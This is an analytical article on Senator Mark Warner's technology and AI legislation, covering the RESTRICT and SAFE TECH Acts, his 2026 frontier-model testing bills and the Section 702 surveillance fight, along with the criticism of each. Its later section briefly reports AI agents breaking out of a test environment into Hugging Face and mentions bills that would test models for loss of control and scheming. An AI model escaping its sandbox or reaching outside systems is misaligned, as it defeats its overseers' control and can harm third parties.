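# Criticisms and assessments of Mark Warner's approach to AI and technology regulation

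## Warner's record and his case for regulation

Mark Warner is a Democratic senator from Virginia and the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Since 2021 he has sponsored bills that would make social media companies easier to sue and let the Commerce Department restrict technology from foreign adversaries. A bill he sponsored in 2026 would require developers to give the government access to their most powerful AI models before release. Congress has enacted none of these bills. Civil liberties groups object to the power the bills would give the government and to their likely effect on speech. AI safety advocates ask whether Warner prioritizes near-term harms, such as deepfakes and job loss, over the risk that advanced AI contributes to mass casualties or escapes human control. Industry and Republican critics object to the cost and to central authority.

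### A technology investor in the Senate

Before entering politics, Warner co-founded the venture capital firm Columbia Capital and invested early in mobile phone companies. He served as governor of Virginia from 2002 to 2006 and entered the Senate in 2009. He became chairman of the Intelligence Committee in 2021. When Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, he became vice chair, the post held by the minority party's senior member. He also sits on the Finance, Banking and Budget committees, as PYMNTS noted in *Top Democrat Unveils Broad AI Agenda With Focus on Financial Risk*.

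Those seats explain much of the range of his bills, which run from foreign espionage to tax breaks for data centers. Warner does not sit on the Commerce Committee, which handles most technology legislation and which Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, now chairs. This is a handicap because most of his main proposals have to pass through that committee.

His early technology bills dealt with social media. The DETOUR Act would have banned "dark patterns," interfaces that trick people into handing over personal data, and the ACCESS Act would have required the largest platforms to let users take their data elsewhere. AI became a substantial part of his public record in April 2023, when he asked the heads of several AI companies to prioritize security, combat bias and release new products responsibly. He also said that beyond industry commitments "some level of regulation is necessary" (Reuters, *US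 senator urges AI company CEOs to take steps to address risks*, 2023). He has worked on AI steadily since. In June 2026, Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) announced an AI Labeling Act, with the Democrat Brian Schatz of Hawaii and the Republican John Curtis of Utah, that would require labels on AI-generated content.

### The lesson he draws from social media

Warner gave his fullest case for AI rules in a floor speech on July 21, 2026, published by his office in *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026). He began by saying that Congress "largely stood on the sidelines" while social media reshaped the country's politics, economy and children, and that it asked about rules only once the problems were obvious. He has also called Congress's record on social media "a big fat zippo."

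He then ruled out stopping the technology. "We're not putting this genie back in the bottle," he told the Senate, and he predicted five years of disruption "beyond jaw-dropping." If AI is coming regardless, the remaining choice is whether to write rules before or after it does damage. Axios reported in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* that he had distanced himself from progressive positions in his party and rejected a moratorium on data centers, while making AI a defining issue of his 2026 reelection race.

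Finally, Warner argued that the United States needs to build the most trusted models as well as the best ones, because transformative technologies succeed when people have confidence in using them. His examples were electricity, the automobile, the airplane and the internet. He relied most on aviation, where companies report problems and learn from them before they become disasters, and his proposal for voluntary reporting of AI safety incidents copies that system. On this view, regulation supports American leadership. He said as much in a September interview, PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), where he argued that the country could improve safety without losing the race to China.

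Warner's committee work gives him another reason to want quick action. He told the Senate that the worst national security failures often come when officials recognize a threat but don't act until after a crisis. Three years earlier, he had made a similar argument about foreign technology. The government had dealt with the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky, then the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE, then TikTok, one case at a time, and Warner wanted a standing process so that it would not be "playing Whac-A-Mole."

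Warner's best-supported claim is that waiting does harm, and he can fairly say that he was proposing rules for social media while Congress passed none of his bills. But an argument for acting early does not settle which rule to adopt, and his internet example can also be used against him. Congress legislated early for the internet in 1996, when it passed Section 230, which shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Warner has spent years trying to narrow that law. An early rule can be bad from the start or age badly, and most of his critics object to what his bills contain rather than when he wrote them. His claim about trust is weaker. In the speech he listed successful technologies that came under regulation at some point, which does not show that regulation is why they spread.

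Warner is also gloomier in conversation than on the Senate floor. In March 2026 he predicted, in Big Technology's *Senator Mark Warner on AI's Risks*, that unemployment among recent college graduates would climb from about 9% to 30%. He described a law firm that had stopped hiring first-year associates and another firm that had cut its back office from 23 people to three. These are anecdotes, and the interviewer pointed out that overall unemployment stood at 4.4% three years after ChatGPT's release. Warner's assessment of his own jobs bills is more telling. He called them "small incremental steps" at a time that might demand far more. One, with the Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri, would make employers report AI-driven job losses. The other, with the Republican Mike Rounds of South Dakota, would set up a commission on the future economy.

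### The bills his critics discuss

The SAFE TECH Act, the oldest of the bills at issue here, would narrow Section 230, opening platforms to more lawsuits over advertising, harassment and civil rights violations. *Legislation to Reform Section 230 Reintroduced in the Senate, House* (2023), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, shows that all of the lawmakers who reintroduced it in 2023 were Democrats. The RESTRICT Act, which would let the Commerce Department review and restrict technology from foreign adversaries, had much wider backing. Warner introduced it with John Thune of South Dakota, now the Senate majority leader. *Senators Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tackle National Security Threats From Foreign Tech*, also from Warner's office, names 12 senators, six from each party.

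Warner's AI proposals have moved from voluntary measures toward compulsory ones. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which he wrote with the Republican Thom Tillis of North Carolina, dealt with reporting security flaws. According to The Record, it would have required the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, either to update its catalog of software vulnerabilities to cover AI or to create a new process for AI flaws. It would also have created an AI security center at the National Security Agency, which Sen. Mark Warner's office (2024) said would conduct research and offer guidance on protecting AI systems from attack. The bill would not have required companies to submit their models for testing.

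By July 2026 Warner wanted mandatory testing of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The term has no single legal definition, and each bill sets its own. His Secure AI Development Act (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026) defines a frontier model by its capabilities, covering any model that performs well, or "could be modified" to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health and safety. This kind of definition can keep up with the technology better than a fixed computing-power threshold, but it leaves developers less certain in advance whether the law applies to them.

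That bill is one of six in the July package, which *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), a booklet from Sen. Mark Warner's office, summarizes. The other five cover very different ground:

- The Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act would make data centers report their energy and water use, and would tie a federal tax break to a high rating under LEED, a certification program for green buildings.
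- The AI AGENT Act would give approved AI agents, programs that act online on a person's behalf, secure access to large platforms, and would oblige them to be loyal to the user. It revives an idea from the ACCESS Act, which would have let people appoint a trusted third party to manage their accounts.
- The SAFE AI Act would bar federal agencies from buying models that can generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.
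- The National Workforce Transition Fund Act would pay for retraining and for grants to employers who keep or redeploy staff.
- The PHD Talent Act would fund faster doctoral programs in fields such as AI and semiconductors.

Two of these proposals partly conflict. The tax break in the data center bill is bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the cost of equipment much sooner than usual. The workforce bill would disallow bonus depreciation for property inside AI data centers for five years and spend the revenue on workers. If Congress passed both as the booklet describes them, the tax incentive for building a greener data center would largely disappear for those five years.

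Warner and Schatz followed with the AI Risk Management and Security Act, which would create an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards. Schatz's office announced the bill on September 24 (Targeted News Service). Five days later Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz objected, partly because he and the Trump administration favor preemption for AI, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

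| Bill | Date | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE TECH Act | February 2021; again February 2023 | Narrow Section 230 so that people can sue platforms in more cases | Lapsed in January 2023 and again in January 2025 |
| RESTRICT Act (S. 686) | March 2023 | Let the Commerce Department review and restrict technology from foreign adversaries | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Secure Artificial Intelligence Act | May 2024 | Improve the tracking and sharing of information about AI security flaws | Lapsed in January 2025 |
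| Framework for America's AI Future (six bills, including S. 5061) | July 2026 | Set rules for data centers, AI agents, abusive imagery, workers, doctoral training and frontier models | Not enacted; S. 5061 went to the Senate Commerce Committee |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | September 2026 | Create an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards | Not enacted; Cruz blocked passage by unanimous consent on September 29 |

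A bill that has not become law dies when the two-year Congress ends, which is why three of the five rows end in January 2025. The 2026 bills face the same deadline on January 3, 2027, and Warner or a colleague would then have to reintroduce any that had not become law. PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* (2026) lists no step for the Secure AI Development Act after its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day Warner introduced it. Belmore reported that the Senate had passed two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the Internal Revenue Service, and sent them to the House.

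### Who thinks well of his work

Journalists who cover technology policy tend to rate Warner's knowledge highly. Big Technology's interviewer wrote that he is widely regarded as "one of the most read-in U.S ..." and promoted the podcast episode as a talk with one of the few senators who understand the stakes. Axios called him a leading voice on AI in national security and consumer protection. These judgments concern his expertise and standing rather than the quality of his bills.

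Endorsements of particular bills are more useful evidence, though nearly all the published ones come from Warner's office, which had good reason to choose favorable ones. The SAFE TECH Act had the longest list of endorsers in 2023, including civil rights organizations such as the Legal Defense Fund and Color Of Change, the children's media group Common Sense, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group whose deputy director called the bill "an important step forward for platform accountability." The Anti-Defamation League was more reserved, welcoming the senators' efforts and looking forward to helping "refine" the text.

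The sheet of supporting quotes that Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) released with the July 2026 package names nine people, all of whom supported one of three bills.

According to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, the data center bill's supporters include Keisha Sedlacek of the Chesapeake Bay Foundation, Elizabeth Beardsley of the U.S. Green Building Council, Connor Kish of the Sierra Club's Virginia chapter and the Virginia League of Conservation Voters. Kish called the bill a "critical first step" and asked for further reforms. The Green Building Council's support should carry less weight because the council runs the LEED program, which the bill would make a condition of a valuable tax break.

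Veronica Goodman of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and Shalin Jyotishi of the think tank New America endorsed the workforce fund. Jyotishi liked that it was pragmatic and time-limited. The doctoral bill had the support of Tim Sands, the president of Virginia Tech, Sean Hearne of the Southeastern Universities Research Association, Tamara Kinzer-Ursem of Purdue University and Lori McMahon of the University of Virginia. They know the subject well, but universities would apply for the grants.

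Nobody on the sheet from Sen. Mark Warner's office endorsed the Secure AI Development Act, the AI AGENT Act or the SAFE AI Act, the three bills in the package that would regulate AI systems themselves. The bills may have supporters whom the office did not quote. In 2024, the office quoted Christopher Padilla of IBM and the technology trade group ITI in favor of the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, and both praised its reliance on voluntary measures. The office published no comparable praise from industry when Warner proposed mandatory testing.

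Public support for the September bill came from the Senate. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Schatz asked whether companies heading for enormous stock offerings would really regulate themselves. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said the bill could be part of a comprehensive approach "that will help us maintain control." Hawley, a Republican, argued for mandatory testing of models before deployment in a Washington Post op-ed the same day, supporting the principle but not endorsing Warner's bill.

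## Civil liberties objections to the RESTRICT Act and Section 230 reform

Civil liberties groups opposed the RESTRICT Act because it would have given the Commerce Secretary broad power over foreign technology with little outside scrutiny. They argued that the SAFE TECH Act would expose websites to more lawsuits over users' posts, and that websites would delete lawful speech to avoid being sued. Warner often replied by describing what he meant the bills to do, so the wording of each bill matters.

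### How the RESTRICT Act would have worked

The full text of the *RESTRICT Act* (AGORA, 2023) initially lists six "foreign adversaries": China (including Hong Kong and Macao), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The Commerce Secretary could add any government with a long-term pattern, or serious instances, of conduct harmful to US national security. Congressional leaders and committees would receive 15 days' classified notice. Congress could then cancel the designation by a fast-tracked joint resolution, which the president could veto.

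The Secretary's main power covered "transactions," defined as acquiring, importing, transferring, installing, dealing in or using almost any information technology. The bill applied to a transaction if a foreign adversary, or a company under its jurisdiction or control, had "any interest" in it. It included past and possible future transactions and set no minimum size for any of them. The bill's threshold of one million US users or units applied only to a separate power over ownership stakes. Using TikTok would have qualified as a covered transaction because the app's parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese.

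The Secretary could act against a transaction only after finding that it posed an "undue or unacceptable risk," a phrase the bill left undefined. The bill listed risks such as sabotage of communications technology, catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, interference in a federal election, and coercive or criminal activity by a foreign adversary to undermine democracy or steer US policy. It also included a catch-all for any other undue risk to national security or Americans' safety. The Secretary could then ban the transaction or impose conditions ("mitigation measures"), and could do so for a whole class of transactions at once. If the problem was a controlling stake in a company, the Secretary would refer it to the president, who could force a sale.

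The RESTRICT Act would have given anyone harmed by a decision 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The judges could have overturned the decision only if the challenger showed that it was unconstitutional or "in patent violation of a clear and mandatory statutory command." People who sue federal agencies can usually also argue that a decision was arbitrary or lacked evidence. The bill would have removed those grounds and let the government show sensitive evidence to the judges without the challenger seeing it.

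A violation could bring a civil fine of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A willful violation was a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison for an individual, and forfeiture of property used in the offense.

### Could a VPN user have gone to prison?

Three of the groups that opposed the bill used the example of a person who reaches a banned app through a VPN, a service that routes internet traffic through a server in another country. Suppose the Commerce Department has banned TikTok, and Apple and Google have removed it from their US app stores. A student in Ohio turns on a VPN and downloads the app from a foreign store.

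If the department's order had banned using TikTok, a user who downloaded the app through a VPN and used it would have violated the order, because the bill's definition of a transaction included use. If the order had applied only to app stores, her liability would have been less clear. The bill's evasion clause, which began with "no person," prohibited "any other action with intent to evade" the Act or an order under it. A prosecutor could argue that downloading the app through a VPN was such an action. Her lawyer could answer that the order never applied to her, so she had nothing to evade. To convict her, the prosecutor would also have to prove that she acted willfully, which usually means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. A friend who showed her how to do it could face charges too, since the bill also covered anyone who aided or counseled a violation.

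Warner's office denied that the bill would work this way. *The RESTRICT Act's vague and overbroad language is a threat*, by the free speech group FIRE, quotes the office as saying that the criminal penalties would apply only to someone engaged in sabotage or subversion of US communications technology, causing catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure, or interfering in a federal election.

The bill's text did not guarantee that. Those phrases come from the list of risks the Secretary would consider before restricting a product. The section on crimes does not repeat them, and it covers violations of any order, including one based on the catch-all. The bill also defined "person" as "a natural person," meaning a human being, so "no person" is very unlikely to have referred only to companies.

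The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, noted Warner's comments that he wanted to punish companies rather than users, but still said a VPN user could "potentially" face punishment. It gave the maximum sentence as 25 years, although the bill set it at 20. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which trains journalists in digital security, pointed out that courts follow a law's wording over its sponsors' intentions. It cited the Espionage Act, whose drafters could not have foreseen the charges against Julian Assange of WikiLeaks.

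The protection Warner described for ordinary TikTok users depended on the restraint of future prosecutors. Although a prosecution of such a user was always unlikely, he could have written the protection into the bill with one sentence exempting personal use.

### Vague crimes, secret evidence and foreign speech

In April 2023, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers and 13 other groups wrote to Senate leaders opposing the RESTRICT Act. Their letter objected that the bill would make it a crime to break rules the Commerce Department had not yet written (NACDL, 2023). The department could issue those rules without the usual public notice and comment, and each new Secretary could change them. Someone who willfully failed to keep required records could face 20 years in prison, the same penalty as for sabotage.

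The RESTRICT Act's structure was less new than the letter implied. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most US sanctions, also punishes violations of rules that officials write later, and the RESTRICT Act's fines and prison terms match those written into IEEPA. The bigger change was applying this kind of law to apps that tens of millions of Americans use every day. Teenagers installing a video app can't be expected to consult a lawyer the way people who trade with sanctioned countries can.

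NACDL also wrote that the Secretary could add foreign adversaries "without consulting Congress," which leaves out that Congress would get advance notice and could cancel a designation. EFF described the weakness better, writing that Congress could override the Secretary's choice of countries but had no role in deciding which products to ban. The override provision was also carelessly drafted. Its model resolution referred to the bill by a different name, the "Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain Act of 2023."

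The bill's secrecy provisions made the oversight problem worse. It required the Secretary to explain a ban publicly only if doing so was "practicable" and consistent with national security and law enforcement interests. It also exempted records of the review from the Freedom of Information Act. EFF warned that the public might never learn whether officials had the evidence to justify a ban. A company could still challenge a ban under the First Amendment, but it might have to do so without seeing the main evidence against it.

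The Freedom of the Press Foundation went further, arguing that officials could ban platforms for carrying true information that embarrassed them. It relied partly on the bill's language about steering US policy in a foreign adversary's favor. That clause applied only to "coercive or criminal activities by a foreign adversary," words the foundation did not quote. Publishing unwelcome facts would not be enough to meet that requirement. But the bill's catch-all clause had no such limit, so the danger was real, though less direct than the foundation suggested.

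EFF also objected that the bill would bypass the Berman Amendments, which Congress added to IEEPA to stop presidents from using sanctions to block the flow of books, films, news and other information across the border. Federal judges relied on the amendments in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok. The RESTRICT Act would have created a new power outside IEEPA, with no comparable exception for information. It would also have kept existing Commerce Department orders on foreign technology in force "without regard to any restriction or limitation" under IEEPA.

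The bill's text supports this objection. Warner wanted a standing process for dealing with foreign technology, and the Berman Amendments were an obstacle to using it against a social media app. But the amendments also protect Americans' ability to receive foreign speech, and the bill included no replacement for that protection.

EFF rejected some opponents' claim that the bill would let the government investigate any website containing a foreign company's tracking pixel. But it objected that the Secretary could demand user data from companies under review and share it with other agencies in some circumstances. One of its main complaints was that the bill did not address invasive data collection by American companies. It argued that Congress should instead pass a privacy law limiting what every company collects, because a foreign government cannot obtain data that nobody has gathered. EFF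 said the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology also opposed the bill.

### The narrower TikTok law

The RESTRICT Act never came to a vote. In April 2024 Congress passed a much narrower law with Warner's support, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. It named TikTok and ByteDance and gave ByteDance until January 19, 2025 to sell the app's US business. If ByteDance did not sell by then, app stores and hosting companies that carried TikTok would face heavy fines. The law set no penalty for users. The president could apply it to other apps controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but only after public notice and a report to Congress.

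The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law as applied to TikTok on January 17, 2025, citing the government's interest in keeping Americans' data from China. The decision undercut some of the critics' arguments from two years earlier. The Freedom of the Press Foundation had called a TikTok ban "blatantly unconstitutional," and FIRE had said any such rule must use the "least restrictive means possible." The Court applied a less demanding test. It also stressed that its ruling was narrow, and it had no reason to consider a law with open-ended designations and prison terms.

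President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement. In January 2026 a joint venture led by Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX took over TikTok's US business, with ByteDance keeping just under 20%.

The 2024 law showed, as critics had said, that Congress could act against TikTok without threatening its users. It also supports part of Warner's case, because Congress had to write a law around one company, which is the one-at-a-time approach he was trying to end.

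### What the SAFE TECH Act would change

The 2023 text of the U.S. Senate's SAFE TECH Act would remove a service's Section 230 protection for a user's speech if the service "accepted payment to make the speech available" or created or funded any part of the speech. The sponsors wanted to stop platforms from profiting from fraudulent ads, but the exception does not mention advertising.

Where Section 230 still applied, the bill would make it an affirmative defense, so a defendant would have to show by a "preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not) that it is an online service being sued over someone else's speech. Judges can now often dismiss such a case after reading the complaint.

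The bill would also let people seek a court injunction against a service that failed to remove material "likely to cause irreparable harm." A service that obeyed the injunction would be safe from lawsuits over the removal.

Finally, Section 230 would no longer block several kinds of lawsuit:

- discrimination claims under federal or state law, including claims about practices that have a discriminatory effect
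- claims of stalking, harassment or intimidation based on traits such as race, sex, religion or disability
- wrongful death claims
- antitrust claims
- claims under the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue in US courts over violations of international law

Warner changed little between the 2021 and 2023 versions of the SAFE TECH Act, and kept the exceptions that critics had attacked. In *Comments on the "SAFE TECH" Act*, the law professor Eric Goldman pointed out a loophole in the 2021 version. The new burden of proof applied only to "providers" of online services, but every provider is also a "user" of internet access, so companies might have escaped the burden by claiming protection as users. The 2023 version fixed this by referring to any "defendant," but left the same loophole in the injunction clause. It also changed the burden of "proving" the defense to a burden of "persuasion,"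 which might give judges slightly more room to dismiss a case early.

### Would websites delete lawful speech?

The critics' argument depends more on the cost of being sued than on the chance of losing. If a restaurant owner sues a review site over an honest but harsh review today, the site can immediately ask the judge to dismiss the case. Goldman argued that under the bill, the owner could allege, truthfully or not, that the site had paid for the review, and the judge might then have to let the case proceed to gathering evidence. Deleting the review would cost the site much less than defending it. EFF also predicted that services would remove speech to avoid lawsuits, and added that marginalized speakers lose the most when they do.

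Goldman conceded that Section 230 was already an affirmative defense in many courts, and that judges routinely dismissed cases anyway. The critics' prediction is plausible, but the bill's text doesn't make it certain, and how much the bill would slow cases down would depend on how judges read the new burden.

EFF illustrates the problem with the injunction clause using a case in which a lawyer sued a woman named Bird for defamation over a bad Yelp review. Bird did not defend the case, so the lawyer won by default and the judge ordered the review removed, though no court had decided whether it was defamatory. Section 230 stopped the court from enforcing that order against Yelp, but the SAFE TECH Act might have allowed it. The requirement of "irreparable harm" offers limited protection because people seeking injunctions routinely claim it, and in a default judgment nobody contests the claim.

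Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, argued in *Now It's The Democrats Turn To Destroy The Open Internet* that powerful men would have used the bill to suppress the #MeToo accusations against them. He and Goldman also expected people removed from platforms for racist posts to sue under the civil rights exception, claiming discrimination. The bill would make such suits easier to bring because the exception would override all of Section 230, including the separate provision that protects services when they remove objectionable posts in good faith. Those plaintiffs would still have to prove discrimination, and several of the people Goldman cited as examples had sued even with Section 230 in place.

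Warner answered many of these points in a Q&A that Techdirt reproduced. He denied that the bill would chill speech, arguing that threats and harassment already silence "far too many racial minorities, women, and other marginalized groups" by driving them off social media. He said civil rights groups had helped develop the bill and strongly supported it. He also stressed that losing Section 230 protection does not make a company liable. A plaintiff would still have to show that the company broke a law and caused harm, and the First Amendment would still apply.

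Civil rights groups that supported the change, such as the Legal Defense Fund and Color Of Change, were concerned that Section 230 immunity can prevent a court from ever considering whether a platform helped someone discriminate. In 2018, fair housing organizations sued Facebook over tools that let advertisers hide housing ads from particular groups of people. Facebook invoked Section 230 before settling the next year.

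Warner's point about harassment is good, and the critics gave it too little attention. Speech that drives other people offline also harms free expression. EFF acknowledged that the bill would give some users a remedy they now lack. But Warner's assurance about liability does not address the argument about legal costs, since a company can win every case and still decide that hosting controversial posts is too expensive.

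Warner was also candid about the paid-speech exception, writing that Section 230 would not apply to "any paid content" and giving ads and marketplace listings as examples. Goldman and EFF showed that the wording could reach much further, to web hosts, paid newsletters and the comments section of a subscription newspaper. Two years later, in 2023, Warner could have limited the exception to advertising but didn't. The harassment and civil rights exceptions are easier to defend because they apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, whereas the paid-speech exception can apply to a service because of how it makes money.

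### Warner and warrantless surveillance

EFF ended its discussion of the RESTRICT Act's investigative powers by urging readers to demand changes to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without individual warrants. The agencies also collect Americans' messages to and from those foreigners, and the FBI can search them without a warrant. Warner has been one of the law's main Democratic supporters, and in 2026 he negotiated a long-term renewal with Republicans.

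On June 4, 2026, the advocacy group Demand Progress accused Warner of being "the Democrats' chief advocate for handing over unchecked spying powers" to the Trump administration, in *After Pulte, Rs & Ds Demand FISA Reform While Warner Gaslights*. Warner was then campaigning against Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official with no intelligence background, as acting director of national intelligence. Demand Progress argued that Congress needed to limit the spying powers because Trump could replace Pulte with someone just as willing to misuse the office.

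Critics said the bill Warner negotiated did little to limit searches for Americans' information. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, found that only seven of the bill's 20 provisions dealt with these searches and that none required a warrant. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center said on social media that one provision would remove existing restrictions on using such information in criminal prosecutions, Common Dreams reported.

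The renewal failed in the Senate on June 5. Demand Progress, in *Senate Stops Warrantless Section 702 Reauthorization* (2026), took the vote as proof that no renewal could pass without a warrant requirement. The vote doesn't prove that, because some senators had switched sides over Pulte, as Goitein acknowledged. Common Dreams reported that Warner himself voted against advancing the bill after denouncing Pulte's appointment.

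Five days later Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, offered a nine-month renewal with warrant requirements. Demand Progress, in *Senate Surveillance Hawks Shoot Down Deal to Renew FISA* (2026), listed Warner among those who would rather let the law expire, although the objection came from John Cornyn, a Texas Republican. Warner said that day that he could support a short extension if the principal deputy director, Aaron Lukas, ran the agency in the meantime. He told reporters that it would be "totally the responsibility of Donald Trump" if the program shut down (Roll Call's *Democrats rebuff Trump pitch on surveillance authority* (2026)). He repeated the charge a week later in *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on FISA & Clayton Process* (2026), calling White House "chaos and confusion" the biggest obstacle to a deal.

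These statements explain why the renewal stalled, but they do not address whether a warrant should be required. Warner's concern about Pulte strengthens the case for a warrant, because requiring a judge's approval would protect Americans no matter who ran the intelligence agencies.

Section 702 expired on June 12, but existing court orders allow collection to continue until March 17, 2027. In November, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, were pushing for renewal before the new Congress arrived. Himes had said openly that waiting would produce "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Some Republicans wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, but that question was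 still unsettled on November 18, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

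## Whether his AI agenda neglects the gravest risks

Warner's early work on AI concentrated on near-term harms such as election deepfakes and market manipulation. He did not propose mandatory testing of frontier models until July 2026, or enforceable safety standards until September. People who fear that AI could cause mass casualties or escape human control can fairly ask why those proposals took so long, and whether either bill would keep a dangerous model off the market.

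### The case against his priorities

The criticism starts from the difference between recoverable and irreversible harms. Congress can outlaw a type of deepfake after the first scandal and pay for retraining once layoffs begin, but if a model helps someone start a pandemic, no later law will undo the deaths. Some of the people building the technology think an even worse outcome is possible. Common Dreams quoted Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. If that estimate is right, a senator with limited time and influence should spend them on frontier models first.

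Warner's priorities invite this criticism, but advocates who make it have generally addressed Congress as a whole rather than him. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (June 2024) covered the complaint, along with a proposal for a federal agency or coordinating body to enforce safeguards on "only the very largest and most advanced models." The proposal came from four senators, including the Republican Mitt Romney and the Democrat Jack Reed, but not Warner.

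The public statements of members of Congress give the general complaint some support. *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, used Claude to research every member individually and score their statements. The scores measured how seriously members took artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work, or AGI), how concerned they were about existential risk, and how much they focused on competition with China. The post compared these scores with ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that follows Congress. Few members had said anything that took AGI seriously, and Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 of them. Party made no obvious difference to awareness of AGI, and it affected concern about existential risk only at the extremes.

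These scores are one AI model's reading of public quotes and don't measure bills or committee work. A member who says little in public may still care a great deal. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* drew on proposed bills as well as statements and found that views largely followed party lines, with Democrats wanting more guardrails. The two results are compatible, since a member can favor regulating AI without having thought about AGI. Neither helps much in judging Warner, and the LessWrong post dates from January 2026, before he proposed either of his testing bills.

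### How his emphasis changed

In November 2023 Warner told students at Georgetown University that faith in elections and faith in public markets faced the "most immediate risk in terms of a large-scale massive undermining," The Hoya reported. That view was defensible at the time, because a presidential election was a year away and the AI models of 2023 were much better at imitating people than at breaking into computer systems.

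His bills followed the same priorities. In December 2023 he introduced the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act. According to Barnabi's *Sen. Warner leads introduction of legislation to require financial regulators*, the bill would have a council of regulators coordinate the response to AI threats to market stability, including deepfakes. His 2024 bill on AI security flaws relied on voluntary measures.

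Other senators were already going further. A 2025 bill from Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have required the Energy Department to test advanced systems for loss of control and "scheming behavior," according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Warner and Hawley worked together that year on a different bill, about reporting job losses.

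Jobs were still his main worry in the spring of 2026. In April he described himself as "literally, hair on fire" about job losses and repeated his forecast that unemployment among recent college graduates would reach 30% within two years (Semafor's *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a 'hair on fire'* (2026)). The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which tracks graduates aged 22 to 27, had put the rate at about 5.8% in early 2025, below the 9% that Warner used as his starting point. Outsiders can't check much of Warner's evidence because it came from private conversations. He said most chief executives were playing down in public the job losses they described to him.

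If Warner is right about jobs, the near-term unemployment would be a national emergency, and a senator who expected it would be negligent to ignore it. But Congress could still respond to that kind of harm after it happened.

Warner grew more concerned about frontier models at the same time. At the event where he made the jobs forecast, he called Anthropic's Mythos model a "holy heck" moment because it could break into almost any secure system. Anthropic had delayed the model's release so that others could improve their defenses. In Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, Warner doubted that every company would have been so responsible and asked, "who can we rely on before this gets released into the wild?"

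The July package shows Warner partway through the change. Only one of its six bills would require testing of frontier models. In the prepared text of his floor speech, published by his office, he said AI's effects on the country and its culture "could be catastrophic," but the dangers he attributed to frontier models were theft, cyberattacks and help for hostile actors. He did not mention a model escaping its developer's control in that text.

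Two days later Warner spoke about exactly that, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He told Virginia reporters that anyone who wasn't scared "ought to be." He said the country could not rely on "the goodwill of some of these tech CEOs" (Belmore's *Warner unveils AI legislative package* (2026)). In August he and four Democratic colleagues pressed the Trump administration over its unpredictable oversight of frontier models and its opaque standards for judging their risks (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)).

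By September 24, when Warner and Brian Schatz introduced their bill, safety had become the first thing Warner asked of the Senate. "It feels like this issue has arrived," he said in *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026). He had been working on AI for more than three years by then. By the standard he uses to judge Congress's record on social media, he was also late on frontier models, though earlier than most of his colleagues.

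### What the two testing bills would require

The July bill is the Secure AI Development Act, and the September bill is the AI Risk Management and Security Act. The table's July column follows the text of the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), and the September column follows the accounts in Roll Call and Gatz (2026), in *Warner Warns AI Risks 'No Longer Theoretical'*.

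| | July bill | September bill |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | 21 days, for the National Security Agency (NSA) | 45 days, for the AI Safety Board |
| Safety standards | Best practices that developers may ignore | Binding standards |
| Incident reports | Voluntary | Within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security |
| Penalties | At least $100,000 a day for failing to give access | Up to $250,000 per violation per day |
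| Power to block a release | None | None reported |

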